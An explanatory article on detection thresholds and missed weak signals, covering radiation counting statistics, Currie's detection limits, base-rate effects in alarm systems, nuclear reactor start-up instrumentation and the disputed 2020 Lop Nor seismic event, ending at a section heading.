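# Detection thresholds and rare, weak signals: what monitoring systems miss and whether more thresholds help

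## How a threshold decides what is seen

Most monitoring systems, including smoke alarms, bank fraud filters and health departments' outbreak warnings, compare measurements with a value chosen beforehand, called the detection threshold. Nearly all readings are harmless, and the system raises an alert when one crosses the threshold. In *Optimizing Biosurveillance Systems that Use Threshold-based Event Detection Methods*, Fricker and Banschbach (2009) define a threshold method as an algorithm with two possible outputs, signal or no signal, that signals when some function of its inputs exceeds a preset level. Their examples include sonar and the control charts used in industrial quality control.

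A monitoring system with a threshold can raise a false alarm or miss a real event. People soon find out about false alarms because somebody has to respond to them. Misses are much harder to discover because no alarm prompts anyone to investigate, so an operator can run a system for years with little idea of how much it misses.

### Noise, range and saturation

A Geiger counter is a simple example of this difficulty. Radiation that enters its gas-filled tube ionises the gas, and each ionisation sets off an electrical pulse. A meter counts the pulses that exceed a small set voltage. The pulses are the same size whatever the energy of the radiation, according to La Radioactivité's *Geiger Counters*, so the count can't be used to tell what caused them.

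A Geiger counter clicks even with no source nearby, because rocks, building materials and the sky all supply some radiation. This background rate varies at random even for someone standing in one spot, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Geiger Counter*. When events arrive independently of one another, the count in a fixed time has a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A background that averages 100 counts a minute will therefore scatter by about 10 either way, giving perhaps 93 in one minute and 108 in the next. A source that adds 3 counts a minute can't be distinguished from that scatter. The noise floor is the level of background fluctuation below which nobody can tell a signal from no signal. A perfectly steady background, even a high one, would not hide the source, because one could subtract it.

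The tube fails in a worse way at the high end of the scale. After each ionisation it is insensitive for a short while, called its dead time, and doesn't count any radiation that arrives. This hardly matters in a weak field. In a strong one, the tube is insensitive most of the time and its reading stops following the signal, which is called saturation. Accurate counting ends at a few hundred counts a second, according to Oncology Medical Physics' *Geiger Counters*, and inside the beam of a radiotherapy machine the counter can read close to zero. A user might then mistake one of the strongest fields in the hospital for one of the weakest. The Health Physics Society warns against using some models in high fields at all. An instrument's range is the span of signal levels from its floor up to saturation.

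Many survey meters have a switch that changes the scale on the dial but not how the detector counts. *40 Hour Online RSO Training For Industrial Gauge Users*, from AEC Radiation, gives the example of a field of 2.0 milliroentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) an hour on a dial marked from 0 to 5. The needle goes off the dial at the finest setting, points to 2.0 on the next, barely moves on the third and does not visibly move on the coarsest. A wrong setting can therefore hide a signal that the tube registered. One model that UMass Lowell describes has four scales, the highest of which runs to 500,000 counts a minute. That is more than 8,000 a second, far above the rate at which a Geiger tube still counts accurately, so the top scale is useful only with a faster detector plugged in.

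### Moving the threshold

Suppose a technician counts the radiation from a sample for one minute, does the same for an empty holder (a blank), and subtracts the second count from the first. If the background averages 100 counts a minute and the sample is clean, the net count averages zero. Because both counts fluctuate, the net count varies more than either one, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200). Suppose also that a few samples contain a weak source that adds an average of 30 counts a minute. The technician has to choose the net count at which to declare a detection.

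| Threshold (net counts) | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16% | 85% |
| 23 | 5% | 68% |
| 33 | 1% | 42% |

Recall is the share of real events, here sources, that the system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Each step down the table reduces false alarms but misses more sources. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the system to a different point on this curve. A low enough threshold always gives 100% recall, because it sets off an alarm on every sample.

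Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the curve does not show. Washburn, quoted by Fricker and Banschbach, thought the consequences of the two errors usually differ so much that they are hard to measure on a common scale. He concluded that, in practice, people do not formally optimise the false-alarm rate.

A better measurement moves the curve itself. If the technician counts the sample and the blank for four minutes each, the source contributes four times as many counts, but the scatter only doubles. With the threshold still set for 5% false alarms, recall rises from about two thirds to 99%.

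### Currie's two limits

Until 1968 chemists had no agreed way to determine how weak a source such a measurement can find. Lloyd Currie, of what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collected eight ways to calculate the "detection limit" from the literature and applied them to one measurement, a ten-minute count with a background of 20 counts a minute. The largest result was nearly 1,000 times the smallest, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*. The results differed partly because authors used the same words for the amount a method can detect and the amount it can measure accurately. Currie separated these and also split detection itself into two quantities.

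The critical level, L_C, is a line for the reading. The technician declares a detection when the net count exceeds it, so it is a detection threshold in the ordinary sense, and the tolerable false-alarm rate fixes where it goes. For a rate of 5% it has to sit 1.645 standard deviations above zero, because a normal distribution has 5% of its area beyond that point. Write B for the background count. With a paired blank (one that the technician counts for the same time as the sample) the standard deviation of a clean net count is √(2B), which gives

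L_C = 1.645 × √(2B) = 2.33√B

The detection limit, L_D, describes the source instead. It is the true average signal that will push the reading over L_C 95% of the time. It must therefore lie above L_C by 1.645 standard deviations of its own scatter, which is slightly wider than before because the counts from the source fluctuate too:

L_D = L_C + 1.645 × √(L_D + 2B)

Solving for L_D gives

L_D = 2.71 + 2L_C = 2.71 + 4.65√B

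where 2.71 is the square of 1.645. For a background of 100 counts the critical level comes to about 23 and the detection limit to about 49.

Sources between those two numbers are detected unreliably. A source worth exactly 23 counts produces readings centred on the critical level, so half of them fall below it and the technician misses the source. The miss rate is still about a third at 30 counts and about a fifth at 36, and it falls to 5% only at 49. Sources below the critical level are sometimes detected too. A source worth 10 counts will exceed it in about 18% of attempts, partly because of fluctuations in the background.

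*Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2015), a chapter of a manual for radiation laboratories that dates from 2004, says that nobody should compare a measured result with the detection limit, L_D, to decide whether something is there. People often make this mistake, treating L_D as the alarm line. With the numbers above, a technician who dismisses every reading under 49 will miss a 49-count source half the time, ten times the rate that the limit is meant to guarantee.

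The terms are still not standardized. In the DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's *Detection and Quantitation* (2026), US Defense Department guidance on chemical analysis, "detection limit" means what Currie called the critical level, and "limit of detection" means his L_D. The workgroup also asks for error rates of 1% instead of 5%, which would raise the two values in the example to about 33 and 71. It still agrees with Currie on the underlying concepts, and it treats a result below the critical level as inconclusive because a substance present at exactly that concentration has a 50% chance of being missed.

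Both formulas rely on the Poisson rule, and EPA lists ways it can fail. The normal approximation works well for blanks of about 100 counts or more. If the blank averages only 0.693 counts, there is a 25% chance that it gives none while a clean sample gives at least one. The formula sets the threshold at zero when the blank gives no counts, so these samples cause false alarms, and the total false alarm rate is above 25%. Contaminated reagents or an unstable background can also widen the scatter beyond the square root of the count. The laboratory then has to measure the scatter from repeated blanks, generally at least 20.

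A laboratory can check its supposed detection limit directly by adding that amount of the substance to each of ten control samples and running them as usual. If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance of three or more misses in ten is about 1%, so a laboratory that gets three should conclude that its limit was too low. Each of these samples is a simple planted signal, a known event that someone puts into a working system to test whether the system catches it.

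### When almost everything is harmless

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a laboratory with fifty samples, where it means investigating two or three false alarms, but unworkable for a system that monitors a million events a day, where it means about 50,000.

If ten of a computer service's one million sessions are malicious, the base rate, meaning how common the event is among everything monitored, is one in 100,000. A detector with a recall of 90% flags nine of the ten. If its false-alarm rate is only 0.1%, it still flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions. Nine of the roughly 1,009 alarms are therefore real, so the precision, the share of alarms that are real events, is just under 1%.

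Improving recall so that the detector caught all ten events would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about nine in a million. Most alarms can be false even when events are more common. In an example from a UT Austin lecture, attacks make up 1% of traffic and the detector correctly classifies 90% of both attacks and harmless connections, yet about 92% of its alarms are false.

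In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how false alarms would affect intrusion detection on a small office network. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a third of the alarms would be false. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real, and he thought nobody would care by then when the alarm went off. He based that last step on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, and noted that nobody had run the experiment on computer-security staff. Evidence from public health is closer to a field observation. Fricker and Banschbach quote a researcher who found that most health monitors had learned to ignore outbreak-warning systems that raised an alarm almost daily.

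The same arithmetic also makes recall hard to estimate. In the example, the unflagged sessions contain one malicious session in about 999,000. Without the detector, they would contain ten in a million. In both cases, more than 99.99% of unflagged sessions are harmless. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse and sees no cause for concern, which is reasonable if the only question is whether a given unflagged session is safe. But a reviewer who checked a few thousand unflagged sessions at random would most likely find nothing malicious, whether or not the detector worked. Estimating recall requires either a very large sample from below the threshold or planted signals.

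### Four causes of a miss

To say that a system missed something leaves open where the signal was lost, and the repair depends on that.

The signal may lie under the noise floor. For the source that adds 3 counts a minute, a lower threshold is no remedy. Even a threshold of zero would flag 58% of such sources along with 50% of clean samples, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. What helps is a more sensitive instrument, shielding against the background, or time. AARST's *Performance Specifications for Instrumentation Systems Designed to Measure Radon Gas in Air* (2015), a standard for radon monitors, includes a version of Currie's formula with the counting times written out:

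detectable rate = 2.71/t_s + 3.29 × √(R_b/t_b + R_b/t_s)

Here R_b is the background rate, and t_s and t_b are the minutes spent counting the sample and the blank. At 100 background counts a minute, counting each for four minutes instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable source from 49 counts a minute to 24. Spending less time raises the limit. According to NRC guidance on surveying old nuclear sites, a detector sweeping across a surface can have a much higher detection limit than the same detector held still.

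A second cause is that the event falls outside the instrument's range, as with the saturated Geiger tube in the radiotherapy beam. Some radiation also never reaches the detector. EPA's *Field Measurement Methods and Instrumentation* (2000) describes thorium-230 on a surface under paint, dust, oil or moisture. Thorium-230 emits alpha particles, which do not penetrate the covering, so the detector above it may register nothing. Counting for four minutes instead of one would not help. This is a blind spot, a class of events that the system misses every time rather than by chance. Surveyors get around it by sending samples to a laboratory.

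Sometimes the instrument records the event, but the reading falls below the threshold. The 30-count source, for example, produces a net count of only 19 in some minutes. A second measurement may well correct a chance miss like this, which is one argument for surveying the same place repeatedly. Old readings can also help if someone kept them. Suppose three separate measurements of a sample, each with its own blank, give 18, 21 and 20 net counts. None reaches the threshold of 23, but their sum is 59, and the critical level for the sum of three is only about 40, so together they amount to a detection. Someone who had only three entries of "not detected" could not work that out. EPA therefore tells radiation laboratories to report every result as obtained, even one below zero, and never to write "less than" the detection limit. The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup, by contrast, tells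 chemical laboratories to report a non-detect as less than the limit of detection. This makes tables cleaner but discards the readings that a later analyst would need to add up.

The last cause is a filter that discards a signal after the instrument has recorded it. Surveyors now often log readings continuously while they move and analyse them afterwards. NRC's *Minimum Detectable Concentration for Continuously Collected Data* warns that combining several readings into one improves the statistics for a broad area but can hide a small hotspot. Suppose each reading averages 100 background counts and a hotspot adds 60 to just one of them. That reading is six standard deviations above the background. Averaging it with nine ordinary neighbours reduces the excess to 6 counts and the standard deviation to about 3, so the hotspot is now less than two standard deviations above the background. Someone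 who reviews only the averages cannot tell that the raw data contain an obvious hotspot.

### What "several thresholds" can mean

When a monitoring system misses an event, people naturally ask for more thresholds, but they use that phrase for arrangements that have little in common.

In the weakest version there are several cut-offs on a single score. The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup has an example with cut-offs at concentrations of 2, 4 and 10. The laboratory reports a result of 3 or 5 with a flag that marks the number as an estimate, and a result of 15 without one. All three cut-offs apply to the same measurement, so none of them can recover a substance that the measurement failed to pick up. They only grade the response. Much the same holds if the technician with the Geiger counter sets an amber alert at 14 net counts and a red one at 23. The amber line raises recall for 30-count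 sources to 85%, but a single threshold at 14 would have caught exactly the same sources with exactly the same false alarms. The grading is still worth something, since amber can trigger a cheaper reaction than red. If that reaction is a second and longer count, the system really does get better, and the second count deserves the credit. (A chain of this kind, where a cheap first stage decides what a costlier stage examines, is a cascade.)

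Using several instruments with different ranges can provide information that no choice of threshold on a single instrument could. NRC mentions one dose meter for fields below 200 milliroentgens an hour and another, an ionisation chamber, for fields from milliroentgens up to whole roentgens. The chamber gives a usable reading in fields beyond the first meter's range. Where the ranges overlap, each instrument can also be used to check the other.

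The remaining arrangement joins several detectors by a rule, usually "any" or "all". Under "any", one alarm is enough. If each of n detectors has a false-alarm rate a, and they err independently, the chance that at least one of them gives a false alarm is

1 − (1 − a)^n

If any one of several independent detectors can raise the alarm, and each has a false-alarm rate of a, then at a = 0.1% ten detectors have a combined false-alarm rate of about 1%, and a hundred have 9.5%. At a = 5%, ten detectors reach 40%. If all n detectors must agree, the combined rate falls to a^n, so three detectors at 5% each give about one false alarm in 8,000. Requiring agreement also lowers recall, so three detectors that each catch 90% of events agree on only 73% of them.

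Whether it helps to raise an alarm when any detector crosses its threshold depends on whether the detectors measure the same event. If three counters measure one sample, each with its own blank, their thresholds must rise from 23 to 30 counts to keep the joint false-alarm rate at 5%. Each counter then detects a 30-count source only half the time, but the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5%, compared with 68% for a single counter with a threshold of 23. Adding the three raw counts and applying one threshold to the total raises the chance to 97%, because the total includes how close each counter came to its threshold, which is lost when only the alarms are combined.

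With ten counters in ten rooms and a source in one of them, every threshold has to rise to 36 counts to keep the joint false-alarm rate at 5%. Recall for the 30-count source then drops to about a third. Each added room extends coverage but makes the system worse at catching a weak source in the rooms it already covered.

Fricker and Banschbach study this second situation, with hospitals in place of rooms. In their model, an outbreak shows up at a single hospital, while the expected number of false signals is summed over all hospitals. BioSense, the US national system, took in data from 563 facilities in 2008. If each had produced a false signal on 1% of days, investigators would have had five or six to deal with every day. Fricker and Banschbach propose setting lower thresholds where an attack is more likely and higher ones elsewhere, with a fixed limit on false signals. On hypothetical systems,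 this improved performance by 20 to 40%. The gain depends on the estimate of where an attack would come, and that estimate could be wrong.

The other weak point is the assumption that detectors miss events independently. Under that assumption, the formula for "any" has a counterpart for recall, 1 − (1 − r)^n for n detectors with recall r, so three detectors that each catch half of all events should together catch 87.5%. This holds when the misses come from chance fluctuations, as with the three counters on one sample, but not when they share a cause. For example, ten Geiger counters over a painted-over patch of thorium-230 will all read ordinary background because the paint blocks the alpha particles.

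## Reactor start-up: one quantity, three overlapping instruments

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission releases two or three more neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. When k is below 1, the reactor is subcritical, and the reaction dies out unless something keeps supplying neutrons. When k is 1, the reactor is critical and the reaction sustains itself. When k is above 1, the reaction grows. Operators start a reactor by raising k, usually by pulling out neutron-absorbing control rods or removing an absorber from the water. They track the start-up by measuring the neutron flux, the number of neutrons that cross a square centimetre each second, which rises and falls with the power.

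NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text on a pressurised-water design, puts the span of the flux at 12 decades (powers of ten), from complete shutdown to 200% of full power. IEEE's *Reactor instrumentation* gives ten or eleven and states that no single detector technology covers the whole span. On a dial marked from 0 to 120% of full power, a thousandfold rise from 10^-10 to 10^-7 would not visibly move the needle.

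### Three ranges

The Westinghouse plants divide the span among three instruments.

| Range | Detector | Readings | Limit at the bottom | Limit at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Proportional counter | 1 to 10^6 counts a second | Few neutrons among many gamma rays | Dead time, damage from high current |
| Intermediate | Compensated ion chamber | 10^-11 to 10^-3 amperes | Current from gamma rays | Scale too coarse near full power |
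| Power | Uncompensated ion chamber | 0 to 120% of full power | About 1% of full power | Saturation |

The source-range counter contains boron trifluoride gas and gives a pulse for each neutron it captures. Gamma rays also produce pulses, and after a reactor has run for a while, gamma rays from its fission products far outnumber the neutrons. In a proportional counter, unlike a Geiger tube, gamma rays produce smaller pulses than neutrons do, so a discriminator circuit can reject every pulse below a set height. Integrated Publishing's *Source Range Nuclear Instrumentation* adds that many plants surround these counters with lead to block some of the gamma rays.

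At the top of the source range, pulses arrive so close together that the counter misses some during its dead time, the brief period after each pulse when it cannot register another. With a dead time of one microsecond, a counter would register only half the pulses at a true rate of one million a second. The high current would also damage the detector, so operators switch off its voltage once the flux has risen far enough.

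The intermediate-range instrument measures a steady current instead of separate pulses, so it avoids the dead-time problem but cannot sort pulses by height. The chamber is built to subtract the gamma current electrically as a steady background, but the subtraction is only as accurate as the chamber's adjustment. Groh (1997), in *Reactor Start Up and Low Power Operation*, a course for operators of Canadian heavy-water reactors, reports that the gamma signal in those reactors' ion chambers becomes comparable to the neutron signal somewhere below 10^-7 of full power, and the reading no longer falls in proportion to the flux.

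The intermediate-range instrument reads up to full power, but its scale is logarithmic and covers eight decades. The difference between 100% of full power and 109%, the level at which the reactor must shut down, takes up less than half a percent of the dial. The third instrument, the power range, has a linear scale on which that difference is easy to read.

### Handing over from one range to the next

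If one instrument's range ended exactly where the next began, a small calibration error could leave a gap. An overlap prevents this and lets operators confirm that the next instrument works before they stop relying on the previous one.

In the Westinghouse design, the intermediate range comes on scale when the source range reads about 1,000 counts a second. At 100,000 counts a second, the source range trips the reactor (shuts it down automatically). To go higher, an operator has to block that trip, and the controls allow this only after at least one of the two intermediate channels has reached 10^-10 amperes, when the source range reads about 25,000 counts a second. If both intermediate channels are dead, the operator can't block the trip, and the reactor shuts down at 100,000. If the operator could simply switch from one instrument to the next without this check, the start-up would continue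 unmonitored.

The next handover works similarly. Once two of the four power-range channels exceed 10%, the operator may block two trips set at 25%, one on the intermediate range and one on the power range. Nobody can block the trip at 109%. When power falls again, the lower trips return automatically.

Boiling-water reactors have their detectors inside the core, and the detectors' ranges also overlap. According to the BWR Owners' Group's *Position on NRC Regulatory Guide 1.97, Revision 3* (1988), the source range extends to about 0.0005% of full power and the intermediate range starts at about 0.0001%. The intermediate range has ten steps of half a decade each, and the operator turns a switch from one to the next as power rises. The switch resembles the scale switch on a survey meter, except that the reactor shuts down automatically if the operator can't keep the reading on scale.

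### Critical below the indicating range

Overlapping ranges don't help when the signal is too weak for even the most sensitive instrument. Integrated Publishing's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* describes how, when a reactor starts with fresh fuel or after a long shutdown, so few neutrons may be present that the instruments register nothing useful. The operator could withdraw the rods until the reactor goes critical, see no change, and keep withdrawing them. By the time the instruments first respond, power may be rising uncontrollably.

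Very little time would remain to react. In one of Groh's examples, a critical reactor is at one ten-thousandth of full power when k suddenly increases by 0.008. It reaches full power in 2.5 seconds and ten times full power in 3.

Lowering the discriminator's threshold would not solve this, because most of the extra, smaller pulses counted would come from gamma rays. The usual remedy is to put a neutron source in or near the core, such as a capsule in which beryllium gives off neutrons. The source raises the signal to a level the existing instruments can measure.

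The core then amplifies the source. Suppose the source supplies S neutrons a second. On average these produce Sk neutrons in the next generation, Sk² in the one after that, and so on. In a subcritical core the sum converges:

S + Sk + Sk² + ... = S/(1 − k)

The count rate is proportional to this total, so it rises as the core approaches criticality. The table assumes a source that would give 0.2 counts a second without multiplication.

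| k | Amplification, 1/(1 − k) | Counts per second | Inverse count rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 0.05 |

As k rises toward 1, the count rate climbs ever more steeply, which makes it hard to extrapolate, but the inverse count rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at k = 1. Operators can't read k directly, so they plot the inverse count rate against something they control, such as the amount of absorber left in the water, and extend the line to zero to predict where the reactor will go critical.

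Groh teaches the shortcut that if a change doubles the count rate, the same change again will make the reactor critical. In the table, the step from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the count rate, and an equal step reaches criticality at 1.00. Similarly, if the count rate doubles when the concentration of gadolinium, an absorber, falls from 2.9 to 1.9 parts per million, the reactor will become critical after a further drop of one part per million.

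The prediction can be wrong in a dangerous direction if someone reads the count too early. Very close to criticality, the count takes 10 to 20 minutes to settle. Until then it is too low, which makes the reactor look further from critical than it is.

Some source neutrons may also reach the detector by going around the core, and their number doesn't depend on k. If they added a constant 4 counts a second to each reading in the table, the first two readings would be 6 and 8. A line through their inverses would put criticality three more steps away when only one remained. A detector next to the source therefore gives poor warning of criticality, even though its count is high.

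### How strong a source has to be

These problems all arose in planning the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose fuel was uranium dissolved in a molten fluoride salt. The fuel itself produced about 400,000 neutrons a second, because alpha particles from the uranium struck beryllium and fluorine in the salt. *MSRE Neutron Source Requirements* (Engel, Haubenreich and Prince, 1964) calculated whether the reactor also needed an external neutron source.

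Safety did not require it. Engel and colleagues modelled the worst start-up accident they thought credible, in which all three control rods withdrew at once. The reactor would pass through criticality at about 2 milliwatts and reach the trip point of 15 megawatts 7.5 seconds later. If two of the three rods then dropped, the temperatures would cause no damage. They concluded that safety did not require an instrument able to detect the fuel's own neutrons either, since the fuel was certain to supply them.

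During start-up, the controls forbade withdrawing the rods unless a detector registered at least 2 counts a second. The permanent detectors were fission chambers, in which neutrons split uranium atoms in a thin layer and the fragments produce the pulse. They were rather insensitive. With no fuel in the core, they would have needed an external source of 40 million neutrons a second, 100 times the fuel's own output, to register 2 counts a second. Engel and colleagues recommended adding boron trifluoride counters, with over 500 times the counting efficiency, to monitor the filling of the core. This reduced the required source only to 7 million neutrons a second, because the fission chambers still had to register 2 counts a second later, when the rods were withdrawn.

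The calculated fluxes could be wrong by a factor of ten, so they advised measuring in the finished reactor before choosing a source. One candidate, made of antimony and beryllium, loses half its strength every 60 days. It would have had to start at about 400 million neutrons a second to still be supplying 7 million a second after a year. An installed source can fade below the instruments' range if nobody replaces it.

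When a reactor starts with a very weak source, the average source strength does not fully determine how power rises. With only a few neutrons in the core, fission chains die out by chance, and the first one to grow large may come early or late. If the control rods are being withdrawn, a late chain starts at a higher k, and power rises faster. *Kinetics of Low Source Reactor Startups. Part I* (Hurwitz, MacMillan and colleagues, 1963) develops a method for calculating the probability distribution of power during such starts and compares its predictions with weak-source experiments on Godiva, a bare uranium assembly at Los Alamos.

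A longer count reduces the scatter in a Geiger counter's readings but not this randomness, because the neutron population itself varies and an early delay affects everything that follows. A stronger source reduces the randomness by starting many chains at once. Engel and colleagues judged that the Oak Ridge fuel supplied enough neutrons to make the fluctuations unimportant.

### Two restarts with very few neutrons

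A reactor that has run recently usually has plenty of neutrons, because gamma rays from its fission products knock them out of heavy water or beryllium. After a long refurbishment, Units 1 and 2 of the Bruce A plant in Ontario had new fuel and no such supply. Their only significant neutron source was the spontaneous fission of uranium-238, which Groh puts at about 10^-14 of full power for a reactor of this kind. Strong gamma radiation from the old structure ruled out boron trifluoride and helium-3 counters inside the reactor, so engineers installed three temporary fission chambers in each unit to cover 10^-14 to 10^-6 of full power (Olive, Luth and colleagues, 2016, *Use of Fission Chambers for Monitoring Neutron Flux for the First Start-ups*).

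They expected about 20 counts a minute from each chamber with the core fully loaded, but the average was 4. At that rate it takes 25 minutes to collect the 100 counts needed for a precision of 10%. Welding, radios, a crane and pump start-ups added electrical noise.

The first sign of trouble came in June 2011, when workers loaded the first fuel channel of Unit 2 right beside a chamber whose count did not respond as expected. They continued, partly because the six channels in the first stage could not form a critical mass. The water also contained enough gadolinium to keep the reactor shut down. At a later hold point, they found the chamber was about 30 centimetres out of position.

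Its position did not explain why all the chambers read low. In workshop tests, the chambers had about a quarter of the assumed sensitivity. The engineers also blamed the discriminator. They had set it high enough to exclude every alpha particle from the uranium in the chambers, so it discarded some fissions too.

The trip was set at 2 counts a second, or 120 a minute. That should have been 6 times the count from the loaded core but was 30 times, so the flux needed to reach the trip was five times higher than planned, even though nobody had moved the threshold. The counts followed the predicted pattern once the engineers rescaled the predictions, and Olive and colleagues report that the chambers also behaved as expected when both units first went critical in 2012.

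MIT's 6-megawatt research reactor had a similar shortage after a leak. *Re-starting from scratch* (Kouttron, 2024) reports that staff removed the fuel in early 2023, and by late that year the neutrons from its fission products had nearly run out. The permanent detectors were positioned to read correctly at 6 megawatts, much too far away for a start with so few neutrons. The work had also damaged several preamplifiers, so a low count could mean either too few neutrons or broken electronics.

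The staff repaired the electronics, moved the detectors as close to the core as possible and added temporary helium-3 counters. They gained confidence in the low counts because these were repeatable and changed as expected with the control blades and the reflector around the core. But moving a detector shifts its range without widening it, so the detectors were now too close for normal operation. On the first restart they indicated full power at only 70 watts (the next slide gives 700). Staff had to go through eight rounds of shutting down, moving the detectors outwards and restarting.

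### Has anyone missed a critical reactor?

The clearest case is from Yugoslavia, where an experimental reactor became supercritical on 15 October 1958 during an experiment meant to stay subcritical. The staff noticed because they smelled ozone, according to *The Accident with the Zero Power Reactor on October 15, 1958*. Six people received very high doses of radiation, and one died. The alarm system and the automatic shutdown were not working. *Yugoslavian Criticality Accident, October 15, 1958* adds that no interlock prevented the reactor from starting with its flux recorder switched off. More sensitive instruments would not have helped if they had also been off.

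Another case is harder to interpret. In 2007 the Japanese utility Tepco disclosed that unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi had probably gone critical for up to seven and a half hours during an inspection in 1978, after five control rods slipped. World Nuclear News' *Tepco reveals series of past incidents* (2007) does not mention what the neutron monitors showed. Japan Press Weekly's *7 1/2 hour-long N-plant criticality accident concealed for nearly 30 years* (2007) treats the event as a cover-up, so some of the staff may well have known about it.

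Operators can also fail to notice that a reactor has shut down. At the Callaway plant in Missouri in October 2003, a build-up of xenon, which absorbs neutrons, and a rise in coolant temperature shut the reactor down without the control rods moving. In a paper quoted in correspondence published by the NRC, a Mr Criscione reports that the reactor spent 85 minutes in the source range and that the source-range instruments were off for the first 45. He adds that the NRC believed the operators did not know during that time that the reactor was no longer critical.

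None of these is a clear example of the handbook's scenario, in which a reactor goes critical below the range of its working instruments. In Yugoslavia and at Callaway, instruments that could have helped were switched off.

### Checking that every level is covered

Technicians at Westinghouse plants regularly inject electrical test signals into each channel to check that it reads correctly and trips at the right level. The test signal adds to the real one, so a channel under test can't read lower than the actual flux. The NRC notes that some source-range tests start at the preamplifier, so they include the long cable to the control room.

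But the test signal enters after the detector, so a chamber with a quarter of its rated sensitivity, or one 30 centimetres out of place, would pass all these tests. Only neutrons can check the whole chain. A minimum count rate, such as the 2 counts a second at Oak Ridge, therefore has a second purpose, which is to show that the source is present and that the detector responds to it before anyone moves a rod. Even this check depends on the discriminator setting. At Bruce A the staff tested the trips by lowering the discriminator until alpha particles from the chamber's own uranium raised the count. This checked the electronics well, but it also showed that a low setting can produce a healthy-looking count with hardly any neutrons.

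Engineers disagree about how much protection the lowest range should provide. The source range trips the reactor in Westinghouse plants but normally does not in boiling-water reactors. According to Integrated Publishing, protective functions are unusual in the source range because of its limitations. Westinghouse plants also have an alarm for use during shutdown, set at about ten times the steady count. By the formula S/(1 − k), a tenfold rise means that the reactor has covered nine tenths of the distance to criticality. If k started at 0.90, the alarm would sound at 0.99.

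At high power, saturation could make a detector's reading collapse during the surge it should measure. The power supply of the Westinghouse power-range detectors limits the current to prevent this and keeps the reading high enough to trip the reactor.

### One detector, three ways to read it

Some newer systems cover most of the span with one detector. Framatome (2025), a French reactor manufacturer, advertises a system whose detector sits outside the core and works from 1 up to 2 × 10^10 neutrons per square centimetre per second, though this range is the company's own figure. Framatome also sells a digital system to replace ageing source- and intermediate-range electronics in boiling-water reactors (*Wide Range Monitoring System for Boiling Water Reactors*, 2025).

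The single detector covers its range by working in three modes. At low flux the electronics count pulses, and at high flux they measure the average current. In between they use a method called Campbelling, which measures how much the current fluctuates. If pulses of charge q arrive at random at a rate n, the average current is proportional to nq, but its variance is proportional to nq². A neutron pulse with 100 times the charge of a gamma pulse would contribute 100 times as much to the average and 10,000 times as much to the variance, so gamma rays affect the variance measurement far less. Boiling-water reactors already used variance measurements in their intermediate range in 1988.

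A wide-range detector removes the need to move or switch off a separate low-range counter as power rises. The electronics still have to change modes twice, and the modes need to overlap for the same reason that separate instruments do. The three readings also share one detector, so if it loses sensitivity or sits in the wrong place, all three will be wrong. Comparing the modes can reveal a fault in the electronics but not in the detector. To find a detector fault, the plant needs a second detector or a known source.

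## A tremor at Lop Nor: detected, but too weak to identify

At 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, a seismic station near Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan recorded two very small tremors from the region around Lop Nor, where China tested its nuclear weapons until 1996. The station, PS23, is part of the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs to detect nuclear explosions. In February 2026 the United States said that the station had recorded a secret Chinese test. PS23 had worked properly, unlike the source-range instruments at Callaway, which were off, but the signal it recorded was too weak for outside experts to determine the cause.

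### The accusation and the replies

Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February. He said China had muffled its explosions to conceal them and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave some of the evidence, a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km from the station. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". He based this on a comparison with past explosions and earthquakes, and he thought the signal differed from a typical mining blast (Financial News, 2026). He declined to tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

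China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, a resumption President Trump had announced the previous October. China's large seismometer network could help settle the matter, but it is mostly closed to outsiders. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026) that Chinese seismologists surely have the relevant records.

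The CTBTO first announced that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on that day. On 17 February it published a second statement reporting two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify an explosion, so the data alone did not allow a confident assessment of the cause. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) says it is unclear why the organisation changed its account. The first statement may have been about identification and the second about detection. Even so, a reader of the first could easily have taken the lack of evidence for a test as evidence that no test took place.

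NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that specialises in seismic monitoring, examined the record independently. It found a feature that explosions often produce but earthquakes can too, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found no conclusive evidence either way in satellite pictures.

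### Recording, locating and identifying

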